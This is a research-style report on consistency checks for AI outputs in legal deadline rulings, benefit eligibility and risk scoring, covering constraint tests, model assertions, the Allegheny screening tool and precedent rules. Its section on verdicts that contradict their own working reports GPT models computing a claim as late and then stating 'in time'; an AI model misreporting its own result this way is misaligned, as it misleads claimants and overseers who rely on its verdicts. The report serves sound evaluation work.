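With separate questions, gpt-5.4 broke K2 in four rows and K1 in two of those four. It never broke K3 or K5. Its verdict always agreed with its count of days late, but the count often disagreed with its dates. K3 is easier to satisfy because it tests only whether δ is above zero. If a claim was 61 days late, an error of one day in the deadline doesn't change the verdict.

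Asking the questions together in one request removed every contradiction for gpt-5.4 and gemma. A language model writes its answers in order, and each one depends on the text before it. After writing that the deadline was 10 June, the model can copy that date for ℓ and subtract it from p to get δ. If 10 June is wrong, all the later answers repeat the mistake and still satisfy every constraint. In separate calls, the model must work out the deadline again for each question that depends on it, so the tester can see whether it gets the same date each time.

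The shared request therefore mainly tests whether the model can copy a date and subtract. Llama still broke K2 in all six readable rows, although both dates were in its own output.

An agency might still prefer to get all the answers in one request, because each letter it sends to a claimant should at least be internally consistent. To test whether the answers are also stable, it could send the same request several times and compare the sets of answers.

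The fall in correct verdicts is weak evidence that a shared request makes a model less accurate. For gpt-5.4, the difference is one verdict. For llama, correct verdicts rose from one to four, but Zhyrko and colleagues exclude it from this comparison because its two conditions also differ in other ways.

### Why seven rows can't give an error rate

Even if the seven rows were independent cases drawn at random, four contradictions in seven would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 18% to 90%. The drop from four to none for gpt-5.4 could also be luck, because four changes would all go the same way one time in eight if the format made no difference. Gemma's results point in the same direction, but they come from the same rows.

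The rows are neither independent nor a random sample. Two come from one judgment, and courts are more likely to publish a judgment about a time limit when the claim was late. Only one of the claims was in time, so a program that always answered "out of time" would have matched or beaten gpt-5.4's best score. The unreadable answers were all on three cases, including the two hardest, so the figures for gemma and llama come from an easier subset.

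Seven rows are still enough to identify types of failure, which is what the researchers use them for. Dates changed from one call to the next when the questions were asked separately, and there were subtraction errors in the shared request even though both numbers were in view. How often either happens in tribunal work is still unknown.

Zhyrko and colleagues also ran a larger test of the same kind on a public collection of legal events. They asked about the order of each of 190 pairs of events in both directions. Exactly one direction can be true, so a model that gives the same answer both times contradicts itself. One model did this on 61 pairs (32%) and another on 99 (52%). Ordinary scoring would have hidden part of the problem, because a model that gives the same answer twice still gets one of the two questions right.

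Research on judge models, which grade other models' answers, provides more evidence about shared requests. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, had two judge models decide whether answers to medical and scientific questions met a list of criteria. Judging all the criteria in one request lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings, compared with a separate request for each. The researchers also repeated every judgment five times, and the repeated verdicts agreed less often when the criteria were judged together, again in seven of eight settings. So a shared request can make answers less stable from one run to the next, even though it makes the answers within each run look orderly.

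This evidence is also limited because the criteria weren't logically linked like the six deadline questions, both judges were small models, and the "correct" verdicts came from a majority vote of three stronger models. *QSTN* (2025), which describes a tool for giving questionnaires to language models, cites contrary evidence that asking several questions together can improve performance on some classification tasks.

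### A verdict that contradicts its own working

A single response can also contradict itself if its explanation leads to one conclusion and its verdict is another. Suppose a model calculates a deadline of 9 June for a claim made on 12 June, but its verdict is "in time".

Zhyrko and colleagues looked for this in a separate experiment on the same seven rows. They first removed every sentence from the judgment that stated the deadline, the number of days or the conclusion about timeliness. They then gave four models the edited judgment, the statute and the conciliation rule, and asked for the deadline, the verdict and the arithmetic in one response.

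Six of the 21 responses from three GPT models had a verdict that contradicted the arithmetic. In all six, the arithmetic showed that the claim was late, but the verdict was "in time". Two of the six came from gpt-5.4, whose arithmetic was correct in both. It got three of its seven verdicts right, and would have got five right if a program had derived the verdicts from its arithmetic. Gemma had no contradictions of this kind, but it got only one verdict right.

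Calling a late claim timely is the more serious error, because a missed deadline can end even a strong claim. The six cases are weak evidence that the models tend to answer "in time", because nearly every claim in the data was late. When the arithmetic correctly shows that a claim is late, only a verdict of "in time" can contradict it.

The model had to fill in the verdict field before writing any arithmetic, which complicates the explanation. Zhyrko and colleagues suggest that the model may have committed to a verdict early and justified it afterwards, or may have computed the right answer and then misreported it. Their data can't distinguish the two, although they word their conclusion as the second, writing that the model "computes correctly and then states the opposite verdict". Either way, nobody should rely on the verdict field without checking the working.

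Other research shows that models can commit to an answer early. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a model had to advise whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The prompt encouraged it to lead with its answer, and it began with "Walk". It then reasoned that the car has to be at the car wash, and ended by advising the user to drive. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) reports similar behaviour, in which the reasoning is often sound but the answer doesn't reflect it.

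Putting the working before the verdict doesn't always make the two agree better. In experiments by Zhang, Li and colleagues, judges that gave the verdict before the critique had better agreement between the two in seven of eight settings, and the highest accuracy in five. One possible reason for the better agreement is that it's easy to write a critique that fits a verdict already given. Date arithmetic is harder to fit to a verdict, because it ends in a number that either is or isn't past the deadline. The experiments therefore don't show that the verdict should come first in a deadline calculation.

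A fixed output format can still put the explanation before the verdict. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) describes a format for judge models that does this and forces the model to finish with a complete, readable verdict. With free text, a program couldn't read about 24% of one judge's verdicts. With the fixed format, these failures almost disappeared. The format only makes the verdict readable, so a program must still compare it with the explanation.

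That comparison is simple when the working ends in two dates. For prose, *Beyond Correctness* (2026) defines a contradiction strictly. The two statements must concern the same thing, under the same conditions and at the same time, it must be impossible for both to be true, and the model must not have withdrawn either. If the model first gives a deadline of 10 June and then explicitly corrects it to 9 June, this isn't a contradiction. In the car wash example, the result would depend on whether the final advice to drive counts as withdrawing "Walk".

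### Computing every field from one calculation

Zhyrko and colleagues also built a system in which these contradictions can't occur. A language model reads the judgment and extracts the dated events and the links between them. Ordinary code then finds the event that starts the period, applies the calendar rule and the conciliation pause, and compares the deadline with the date of the claim. All six answers come from one calculation. If the code calculates a deadline of 9 June and the claim is dated 12 June, it can't report a delay of two days or a verdict of "in time".

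The system passes K1, K2, K3 and K5 by design, so passing them is no evidence that it read the judgment correctly. Given facts that people had verified, the code matched the tribunal's verdict in six of seven rows. In the other row, the judgment didn't give the conciliation dates the calculation needed.

The researchers then tested the whole system without human help. They ran two extraction models on full and redacted versions of each judgment, for a total of 28 attempts. The system answered 14 and abstained on the other 14, giving a reason each time. Twelve of its 14 verdicts were right, but only nine of those also had the right number of days. In one of the other three, the system reached the right verdict despite using the wrong starting event and mistaking a workplace grievance for the tribunal claim.

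The system abstains when it can't identify which event starts the period. The models usually extracted the right event, but the code often failed to treat "dismissal" in a judgment as a possible match for "effective date of termination" in the statute.

For a larger test, the researchers moved the starting date in each of the seven rows. They tried 61 dates per row, from 30 days before the point where the verdict changes to 30 days after it, and shifted the earlier events in the story to match. This gave them 427 altered cases.

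| Method | Cases answered | Right, among those answered | Right, among all 427 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma answers directly | 100% | 64.6% | 64.6% |
| Gemma extracts, code computes | 67% | 90.2% | 60.4% |
| Llama answers directly | 100% | 60.2% | 60.2% |
| Llama extracts, code computes | 41% | 82.2% | 33.5% |

On the 286 cases that both gemma methods answered, the system was right 90.2% of the time and the direct method 61.2%. If an abstention counts as an error, the direct method scores slightly higher. Which method is better depends on what happens after an abstention. If a lawyer then reads the file, an abstention only takes some time, whereas a wrong deadline may cause the client to lose the claim.

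Gemma's direct answers were right in 71.6% of the cases on which the system abstained, a higher rate than on the cases the system answered. The system therefore wasn't abstaining on the cases that were hardest for the direct method. It abstained for reasons related to matching events to the statute, which is a different difficulty from that of reading the file and answering directly.

The altered cases can also be used to check consistency without knowing the correct answers. As the starting date moves later, the deadline moves later too, so a late claim should become timely once and stay timely. A reliable method would therefore change its verdict once in each of the seven rows. Gemma's verdicts changed 68 times when it answered directly and 24 times in the version that used code. Llama's changed 117 times and 18 times.

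The accuracy figures have two weaknesses. First, the same code computed both the system's answers and the correct answers for the altered cases, so a misreading of the law in the code would go unnoticed. Second, the 427 cases are variations on seven rows. If the system picks the wrong starting event in one row, it will usually do so for all 61 dates. Zhyrko and colleagues therefore report no significance test on the 427 cases. On the cases that both gemma methods answered, the scores averaged by row were 87.1% for the system and 66.1% for the direct method.

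### Model assertions

The deadline constraints suit one kind of legal question, but Kang and colleagues had earlier proposed a general way to write such checks, called model assertions. A model assertion is a small program that takes the inputs and outputs of one or more models and scores how serious an apparent error is, returning zero if it finds none.

One of their assertions compares the outputs of two models on a self-driving car, one using a camera and the other using lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Each model draws boxes around the vehicles it detects. The assertion projects the lidar boxes onto the camera image and checks whether they overlap with the camera boxes. The simple version in the paper counts only lidar boxes that have no matching camera box. Like C1 in the benefits case, it checks in only one direction, so it would miss a car that only the camera model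 detected.

Other assertions require an attribute to stay the same over time. The developer writes one function that identifies the object and another that lists the attributes that shouldn't change, and sets a minimum duration if necessary. In television news, for example, the same face in the same scene should keep its identity, gender and hair colour. In a benefits office, a similar assertion could require the model to extract the same date of birth for an applicant from every document in the file.

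To measure precision, the researchers examined 50 random alarms from each of six assertions and counted how many came from a wrong model output.

| What the assertion requires | Alarms with a wrong model output |
|---|---|
| A face in one news scene keeps its attributes | 100% |
| A heart-rhythm reading doesn't switch and switch back within 30 seconds | 100% |
| Three vehicle boxes don't overlap heavily | 100% |
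| Camera and lidar detections agree | 98% |
| A vehicle doesn't vanish and return | 96% |
| A vehicle doesn't appear only briefly | 88% |

The two lowest figures rise to 100% if we also count mistakes in deciding which detections belong to the same vehicle. So these alarms all came from real errors, but some of the errors were in the matching step, not in the model's detections. A benefits office could have the same problem if its program confused two applicants with the same name.

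These percentages don't measure how many wrong outputs raised no alarm. The researchers' contacts chose the news footage because it was known to have problems, so precision could be lower on ordinary footage.

Assertions can catch errors that a confidence check would miss, because a contradiction between two outputs can be detected however confident the model is in each. Many monitoring systems send only uncertain outputs to a person. In the video test, the assertions found errors at about the 94th percentile of the model's confidence across its detections.

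The assertions were also short, at no more than 60 lines of code each. Kang and colleagues also used the alarms to improve the models. When an attribute changed unexpectedly, their software used the most common value as the proposed correction, and similar rules filled in missing detections. Training on these proposed corrections raised the video model's score on a standard detection measure from 34.4 to 49.9, without new human labels. The gain for heart rhythms was much smaller, from 70.7% to 72.1% accuracy.

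### From sensors to language models

More recent work applies similar checks to language models. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compares the scores a judge model gives two answers separately with the choice it then makes when it sees them side by side. The judge should choose the answer it scored higher, but in the study, judges often chose the other one.

Such checks compare outputs in small groups, and a set of outputs can be contradictory even when no two of them conflict. Suppose a model outputs three statements: Anna's claim came before Ben's, Ben's came before Carla's, and Carla's came before Anna's. These can't all be true, although any two of them can.

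*Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) tests whole sets of answers. A model receives a file of facts and rules with several statements about it, and classifies each statement as proved by the file, refuted by it or left open. A program translates the answers into logic, and a solver (software that searches for a way to make a set of logical statements true together) tests whether they are compatible with each other and with the file.

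When DeepSeek-R1 answered each question directly, 80% of its answers were right but only 56% of its sets were consistent. Taking a majority vote over 20 attempts at each question raised these figures to 86% and 63%. Voting helped the sets only a little because it treats each question separately. The researchers then had the model revise its answers whenever the solver found a conflict, after which 85% of answers were right and 94% of sets were consistent. Consistency is high partly because the procedure is designed to remove conflicts. Salla and colleagues report that the share of "open" answers hardly changed, which suggests that the model was not avoiding conflicts by giving that answer more often.

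The paper's exact percentages need some caution because its figures don't all agree. DeepSeek-R1's starting accuracy is 80% in one table and 68% in another, with no clear explanation. The method also depends on translating answers into logic correctly. In a manual check, the translation was right about 93% of the time, but the paper describes a sample of 25 cases in each of four subject areas and then reports results out of 40 for each.

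## When an eligibility decision and a risk score contradict each other

The six deadline answers all followed from two dates, so exact rules could link them. An eligibility decision and a risk score have a looser connection, because one is a yes or no and the other is a probability, often of something else. A common rule for this pair is to flag anyone whom the system finds eligible and who has a high risk score. With a cutoff of 0.70, the rule is

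¬(decision = eligible ∧ score ≥ 0.70)

The invented household breaks the rule because it was judged "eligible" and has a risk score of 0.82. Whether this indicates an error depends on what the score is the probability of.

### Four meanings of a high score

| What the score measures | Example | Does "eligible" conflict with a high score? |
|---|---|---|
| The probability that the person doesn't qualify | A check for undeclared income | Yes, unless the law demands strong evidence for a refusal |
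| Something that policy makes a condition of eligibility | A lender's maximum credit-risk score | Yes |
| The probability of a later event | Default on a loan | No |
| The risk of a harm that the service exists to prevent | Priority for housing | No, but "not eligible" may |

Suppose the score of 0.82 is the probability that the household doesn't qualify. By the model's estimate, the household then has an 18% chance of qualifying, so an agency that goes by what is more likely than not should refuse. Under that standard, a decision of "eligible" contradicts the score, although the household may still qualify.

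The law may set a different standard of proof. If an agency may refuse only when the probability of ineligibility is at least 0.90, then "eligible" is the right decision at 0.82, and the rule should flag only scores of 0.90 or more. "Eligible" may also mean only that the recorded facts meet the conditions, which is what C1 tests. For example, a recorded income of 1,900 could be under the limit but probably false. The eligibility decision and a high risk score would then both be correct, but a sensible caseworker would ask for a payslip before paying.

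If a lender's policy is to refuse anyone with a default score of 0.20 or more, approving an applicant who scored 0.25 breaks a hard constraint, even if the borrower goes on to repay every instalment. The policy is based on the score itself, so checking the decision against the score is valid even if the score predicts default badly.

Without that policy, both outputs could be right. An applicant can meet the lender's conditions today and still have a 25% chance of defaulting within two years. The lender may be willing to take that risk at a higher interest rate.

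When a risk score measures need, a useful rule would flag people with high scores and low priority. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (2024) describes how Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a score for the risk of adverse outcomes to prioritise people for housing. If a client has too little data for the main tool, staff also score them with a shorter questionnaire, and the county uses the higher of the two scores. A rule that flagged high scores among those selected for housing would flag the people with the strongest claims.

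Even tools that predict similar events can need opposite rules. *AI Mismatches* (2025) compares two that the same county uses to predict child maltreatment. A high score on the Allegheny Family Screening Tool can lead to an investigation, while a high score on Hello Baby leads to an offer of support, which the family can decline. "No support offered" is therefore worth checking beside a high Hello Baby score, but not beside a high screening score, which doesn't entitle the family to anything.

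### What C2 constrains

C2 forbids automatic payment at high risk scores, but it doesn't affect whether the claimant is entitled to payment. If a decision fails C2, the agency should therefore review the case before paying, and it can't use the failure as a ground for refusal.

The score in the invented case is the probability that the payment will turn out to be wrong. A payment can be wrong because the household doesn't qualify, because the amount is wrong, or because the money goes to the wrong account. If the score covers only the first kind of error, 0.82 is a reason to doubt the "eligible" decision. If it covers all three, the score may be high only because the household's rent allowance is hard to calculate, even though the household clearly qualifies. C2 is a reasonable rule either way, but the caseworker needs to know which error the model predicts to know what to check.

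C2 would be a bad rule for a score that measures need, because it would take the households in most danger off the fastest route to payment.

### Choosing a cutoff

A cutoff depends on the costs of the possible mistakes as well as on the risk. Let p be the probability that a payment is wrong, L the loss from a wrong payment, r the cost of a review, and d the harm that a review's delay does to a household whose payment was right. If a review catches every error, automatic payment has an expected cost of pL, and a review has an expected cost of r + (1 − p)d. The review is cheaper when

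p > (r + d) / (L + d)

Suppose a wrong payment loses the agency 400 and a review costs 40. If delay did no harm, the agency should review every file with a probability above 0.10, and a cutoff of 0.70 would be far too high. If delaying a correct payment does harm equal to 800, perhaps because the household misses its rent, the cutoff rises to 840/1,200, or 0.70. With these costs, C2 makes sense only if the agency considers delaying a correct payment twice as bad as making a wrong one.

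When a file is close to the cutoff, chance can decide the result. If repeated runs vary around 0.69 with a standard deviation of 0.02, about 31% of them will reach 0.70. Averaging four independent runs would reduce this to about 16%. The agency could add a band of scores that get a quick check, but the lower end of the band would be a new cutoff with the same problem. Mistakes at a well-chosen cutoff do little harm, because the two actions have the same expected harm there. The 0.82 in the invented case is too far above 0.70 for noise of this size to explain it.

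The formula also assumes that the score is calibrated, meaning that among files scored around 0.82, about 82% of the payments prove wrong. Many scores aren't probabilities. The Allegheny screening tool outputs a number from 1 to 20, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) explains that each number stands for one twentieth of the ranked predictions. An 18 puts a child in the top 15% for predicted risk, but it doesn't mean that the predicted outcome has an 18-in-20 chance of happening.

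An uncalibrated score can still be part of a hard constraint, as in the lender's policy, but it can't show that "eligible" is incoherent, because a score of 0.82 might correspond to a real error rate of 30%. Acting on the score can also make it look badly calibrated. If caseworkers correct the high-scoring files before payment, few of those payments will be wrong, and the scores will seem too high. To avoid this, the agency should count the errors that reviewers find as well as those discovered after payment.

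### When one model produces both outputs

Agreement between a decision and a risk score is weak evidence that either is correct if both come from the same model. Suppose a file contains payslips for 1,900 and 400, and the model misses the second. It may output "eligible" and a risk score of 0.05, which agree, but both are based on an income of 1,900 instead of 2,300. A separate model for the score would help only if it didn't make the same mistake.

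The two outputs can also agree because the score was modeled on the decisions. If developers train a score on caseworkers' past findings of ineligibility, it will reflect the caseworkers' habits as well as the law. If those caseworkers wrongly counted child support as income, the score will be high for the same families that the office wrongly refuses.

Disagreement between the two outputs is more informative because both rest on the same evidence. In the invented case, the model gave a 0.82 probability of a wrong payment but output "pay automatically". Researchers have studied such mismatches by asking language models for both a probability and a decision, then comparing them.

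### Do language models act on their own probabilities?

Two studies published about a month apart seem to give opposite answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered contracts for writing short programs to models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families. A model earned 1 dollar for correct code and lost 1 dollar for incorrect code. For each contract, it had to state its probability of success and then accept or decline, all in one reply. Each model went through 512 series of nine contracts, and the researchers chose the tasks so that it could solve half of them.

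The researchers grouped the decisions by how much the model had earned so far and, in each group, looked for the cutoff that best separated the contracts it accepted from those it declined. For every model, close to 100% of decisions fitted these cutoffs. With equal stakes, a contract is profitable on average when the probability of success is above 0.5. The models were risk-averse, so they required a higher probability.

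The models still made poor decisions because they all overestimated their chances. GPT-4.1 stayed overconfident, and its average profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cautious after failures, and by the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the offers, which raised its profit. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, points out more generally that an agent's choices can be fully consistent with its beliefs and still disagree with the correct answers. He measures that consistency on a continuous scale. One of his test cases is insurance claim triage, for which he could not obtain a credible answer key.

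Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave ten models exam questions that they could answer or skip. A correct answer scored 1, a skipped question scored 0, and a wrong answer cost a penalty λ, which the researchers varied from 0.1 to 100. If a model's confidence in its answer is c, the expected score from answering is c − (1 − c)λ, so it should answer only when

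c ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

The cutoff is 0.50 for a penalty of 1, about 0.91 for a penalty of 10, and about 0.99 for a penalty of 100. The models almost never skipped a question at any penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, their decisions at penalties of 10 or more matched the cutoff between 11.9% and 61.9% of the time, depending on the model. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference. Their stated confidence stayed the same as the penalty rose, which is correct because a penalty doesn't change whether an answer is right.

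These match rates are hard to interpret without the models' stated confidence. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, Llama 4 Maverick matched the cutoff 99.4% of the time at the high penalties, and GPT-5 nano matched it 2.1% of the time. Llama probably did better because its average stated confidence was 99.9%, which made answering everything nearly always the consistent choice, and not because it was better at weighing penalties. GPT-5 nano's average was 81.1%, which is below the cutoff for a penalty of 10.

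The match rate also doesn't measure how large each mismatch is. On the hard exam at high penalties, Qwen3-Next broke the rule in about half of its decisions and GPT-5 nano in about four fifths. But the average distance between confidence and the cutoff in those decisions was only about 0.05 for Qwen3-Next, compared with about 0.46 for GPT-5 nano.

### Why the two studies disagree

| | Barkan and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
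|---|---|---|
| Choice | Accept or decline a programming contract | Answer or skip an exam question |
| Stakes | Always 1 dollar either way | 1 point against a penalty of 0.1 to 100 |
| Cutoff | Fitted to the model's own decisions | Calculated from the penalty |
| What the measure tests | Whether the model follows any steady cutoff | Whether its cutoff suits the stakes |
| Result | Nearly always | Often not at high penalties |

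The same model could produce both results. Suppose it acts whenever its confidence is at least 0.60, whatever the stakes. Its contract decisions would fit a cutoff of 0.60 perfectly. On an exam with a penalty of 10, it would answer at a confidence of 0.80, even though it should skip anything below 0.91. The studies don't conflict where their stakes overlap, because an exam with a penalty of 1 has the same stakes as the contracts, and Wang and colleagues report high consistency for penalties up to 5.

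Neither result is strong evidence that a model uses its probabilities sensibly. A model that accepted every contract would fit a cutoff of zero perfectly, and a model that answered every exam question would look consistent at low penalties.

The tasks differ too. The contract prompt required a yes or no and urged the model to decline if it wasn't confident, whereas skipping an exam question goes against what Wang and colleagues think is a deep habit of answering. The contract format also put the probability just before the decision, so the model could base its choice on the number it had just written. Similarly, the models in the deadline study could copy a date when they answered all six questions in one request.

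*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four simplified diagnosis tasks. A model could diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision, and it separately stated the probability of the illness. The researchers then calculated which relative penalties for a missed illness, a false diagnosis and a deferral would best explain each model's choices. The choices fitted these implied penalties fairly well but not perfectly. All the models had trouble describing their implied penalties and adopting different ones specified in a prompt. An agency could face the same problem if it writes "send to a caseworker at 0.70" in a prompt and the model uses a different cutoff.

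*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out that costs fitted to behaviour can explain any behaviour if they may differ freely from case to case, because the analyst can always give the highest value to whatever the agent did. Yamin and colleagues avoid this by using one set of costs for all the cases in a task. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) goes further by giving models the costs and using tasks with known probabilities, which helps to tell whether a model held a wrong belief or misused the belief it had.

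More capable models may be better at following a stated cutoff. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases, covering screening for kidney disease, the deduction game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability. Others asked for a decision given a cutoff, betting odds, or how bad each type of error would be. The researchers matched these conditions so that a consistent agent would make the same decision under each. For example, a cutoff of 33% matches treating a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm.

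For the most capable models, a single estimated degree of belief per case predicted the remaining answers well. The predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were also accurate for types of instruction that the researchers had left out when fitting their statistical model. Weaker models were much harder to predict. These results suggest that the rigid behaviour in the exam study isn't a fixed feature of language models. However, the statistical model allows a language model's real cutoff to differ from the stated one by a consistent amount, so a predictable model might still apply 0.75 when told to apply 0.70.

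An agency can avoid such contradictions by having the model output only the score and using ordinary code to compare it with 0.70. Wang and colleagues tried this on their exam data, using each model's stated confidence and the correct cutoff. At high penalties on the hard exam, all ten models scored better. GPT-5 nano rose from −0.688 to −0.004 on a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty. But all ten still scored below the zero they would have got by skipping every question, because their stated confidence was much too high. On the school-level problems, GPT-5 nano did slightly worse with the code, because it was right more often than its stated confidence implied. C2 would always pass with this approach, even when the score is inaccurate, because the code guarantees only that the action agrees with the score.

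### A score that sets the default decision

Allegheny County, for example, has a policy that links scores to actions. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool scores reports of possible child maltreatment that the county may investigate or dismiss. Under the policy as of April 2024 (Allegheny County DHS, 2024), a score of 18 to 20 makes investigation the default if the household has a child under 16. A score of 1 to 12 makes dismissal the default if all the children are at least 7. Supervisors can override both defaults.

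As a constraint, the rule for high scores is

¬(score ≥ 18 ∧ child under 16 ∧ report dismissed ∧ no override)

Like C2, it governs what staff do with the case and doesn't determine whether anyone has harmed a child. A high score and a dismissal can both be right, because a family may be at high risk over the next two years even if the latest call describes nothing that needs an investigation.

Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that staff followed the default to investigate in 61% of cases between December 2016 and November 2018; they overrode it in the rest. A program that flagged every override would have flagged the other 39%, even though the policy allowed staff to dismiss those reports.

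The county's own descriptions of the score differ on what it predicts. The 2024 paper defines the predicted event as a judge ordering the child's removal from home within two years. The county's web page, Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child experiencing harm within two years, but a child can suffer harm that never reaches a court. Removal also depends partly on whether the county investigates, so the score partly predicts the county's own actions. The county reduces one source of circularity by not showing the score to the staff who investigate the family.

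After the tool launched in August 2016, some database queries wrongly returned zeros for facts about a family, so it displayed some incorrect scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated the scores that staff should have seen and compared them with the decisions made up to December 2017, which showed what staff did when the scores were wrong. At that time, staff needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss a report with a removal score of 18 or more.

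Staff investigated 66% of the reports that the tool displayed as mandatory investigations. They resisted some of the false labels, but still investigated 57% of the reports that should not have had that label. The 66% includes these wrongly labelled reports, so the rate for correctly labelled ones was higher.

Staff were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and around 30% of the rest. Of the reports they investigated, more than half of the underestimated ones led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests that staff were recognising real need and not just reproducing the model's corrected score.

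De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff could do this because they had other evidence, including information from the call and access to the original records, which were correct even where the tool's queries had returned zeros. They had also learned to screen reports before the tool existed, and staff hired later might not do as well. The tool didn't display the facts behind its score. Displaying them might have exposed the false zeros, or it might have discouraged staff from opening the original records.

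Later studies differ on whether the tool or the staff reduced racial disparities. *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (2023) cites research that found that the tool's recommendations were racially biased and that staff reduced the bias by overriding them. Allegheny County DHS cites research that found smaller gaps between Black and white children after the county introduced the tool. Both findings can be true because the first compares staff decisions with what the tool alone would have decided, while the second compares staff decisions with and without the tool.

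*Rethinking "Risk"* also cites evidence that the tool predicted long-term outcomes from administrative data, while staff looked at the family's circumstances and what was happening at the time. An override could therefore mean either that the score was wrong or that it was right about removal within two years but the current report didn't justify an investigation.

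## Comparing decisions across similar cases and over time

C3 is the only constraint in the benefits case that compares two decisions. It forbids different decisions on the same facts under the same rule, so any change in the facts satisfies it. Suppose the household's income falls from 1,900 to 1,800 and the model's decision changes from "eligible" to "not eligible". C3 passes because the income changed, even though a lower income cannot make a household ineligible under an income limit.

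Three other constraints can compare cases whose facts differ:

- *Invariance*: an irrelevant change must not alter the decision. If a clerk rewords a note in the file, "eligible" must stay "eligible".
- *Monotonicity*: a change that only weakens a case must not improve its outcome. If the model refuses the household at an income of 2,200, it must not accept it at 2,300.
- *Precedent*: a case at least as strong as one that succeeded before must also succeed. If the agency paid a resident household of three with an income of 2,000, it must also pay one with 1,900.

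In symbols, let x ≽ y mean that case x is at least as strong as case y, and rank "eligible" above "not eligible". Monotonicity then requires

x ≽ y ⟹ f(x) ≥ f(y)

Invariance is the special case in which x and y are equally strong, so the rule applies in both directions and the two decisions must be equal. The precedent constraint replaces f(y) with the decision on record for y, which may have come from a caseworker or an older system.

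Someone has to specify what makes a case stronger, and this can be hard even for income. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) points out that a higher income usually makes a borrower more creditworthy, but an exceptionally high income may come from volatile self-employment, which can legitimately count against a loan application. Monotonicity in income is therefore a soft constraint for a lender, but a hard one for an agency that applies an income cap.

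### The precedent rule

Legal cases often have several considerations on each side and no common scale for weighing them. Researchers in legal case-based reasoning represent a case as a set of factors, each favouring one side. *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) sets out two versions of a precedent rule that John Horty developed from this idea.

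A precedent consists of the factors present, the side that won, and the judge's reason, which is the set X of the winner's factors that the judge treated as sufficient. Let s⁻ be the factors against the winner. The decision implies that X outweighs s⁻. In a new case, let t⁺ be the factors for the same side and t⁻ the factors against it. That side must win again if

X ⊆ t⁺ and t⁻ ⊆ s⁻

A precedent binds a new case when the new case has every factor in the judge's reason and no opposing factor that was absent from the precedent. Horty calls this the reason model. In his result model, the new case must have every factor that favored the precedent's winner, so the precedent binds fewer cases.

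Liu and colleagues give an example about trade secrets. In the precedent, the judge ruled for the plaintiff because the defendant had got the secret by deceiving the plaintiff. The plaintiff had also taken security measures. In the defendant's favour, the information was available elsewhere and the plaintiff had disclosed it to outsiders. Case A below is also from the paper, and B and C are variations on it.

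| New case | For the plaintiff | For the defendant | Reason model | Result model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Deception, security measures | Available elsewhere | Plaintiff must win | Plaintiff must win |
| B | Deception | Available elsewhere | Plaintiff must win | Open |
| C | Deception, security measures | Available elsewhere, easy to reverse-engineer | Open | Open |

An AI system that found for the defendant in A would violate the constraint. In C, the defendant has a factor that the earlier judge never weighed, so either outcome is consistent with the precedent.

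Suppose the judge in C finds for the plaintiff, again because of the deception. From then on, deception also outweighs ease of reverse-engineering, so the next case like C is no longer open. *Monotonicity and Noise-Tolerance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation (with Appendix)* (2021) discusses this effect, which Horty and Bench-Capon described earlier. It also notes that following a precedent can't reverse an outcome that the existing cases already required. A checking program needs the date of each precedent, because a decision that was open when the judge made it may look like a violation when checked against later precedents.

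The rule also assumes that past decisions don't contradict each other. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example in which the defendant won a case that was stronger for the plaintiff than one the plaintiff had won. The rule may then require a third case to be decided for both sides, so any output breaks it. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo note in *When Precedents Clash* (2024) that real collections of cases may contain such conflicts, which they resolve using the rank of the courts and the order of the decisions.

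### The legal experiments of 2023

Fluri and colleagues tested invariance and monotonicity on legal decisions. The models they tested are now old, so the rates they found are mainly of historical interest, but their test designs are still useful.

The invariance test used cases from the European Court of Human Rights, each a list of facts. A small language model trained on legal text predicted whether there had been a violation, with 81.6% accuracy. For 500 cases, the researchers had GPT-3.5-turbo reword one fact at a time and checked by hand that the meaning was the same.

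When they reworded a fact chosen at random, the prediction rarely changed, and only if the model's probability had been close to 50%. They then reworded the fact the model weighted most, which they identified from its internal calculations. This reversed 50% of the predictions of "no violation" and 7% of the predictions of "violation". An agency that tested only random facts would have concluded that the model was stable.

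Some of these reversals may have been legitimate, because it is hard to reword a fact without changing its meaning. The sample answer in the researchers' prompt changes "several plots of land" to "numerous land plots", which could matter if a case depended on the applicant's wealth.

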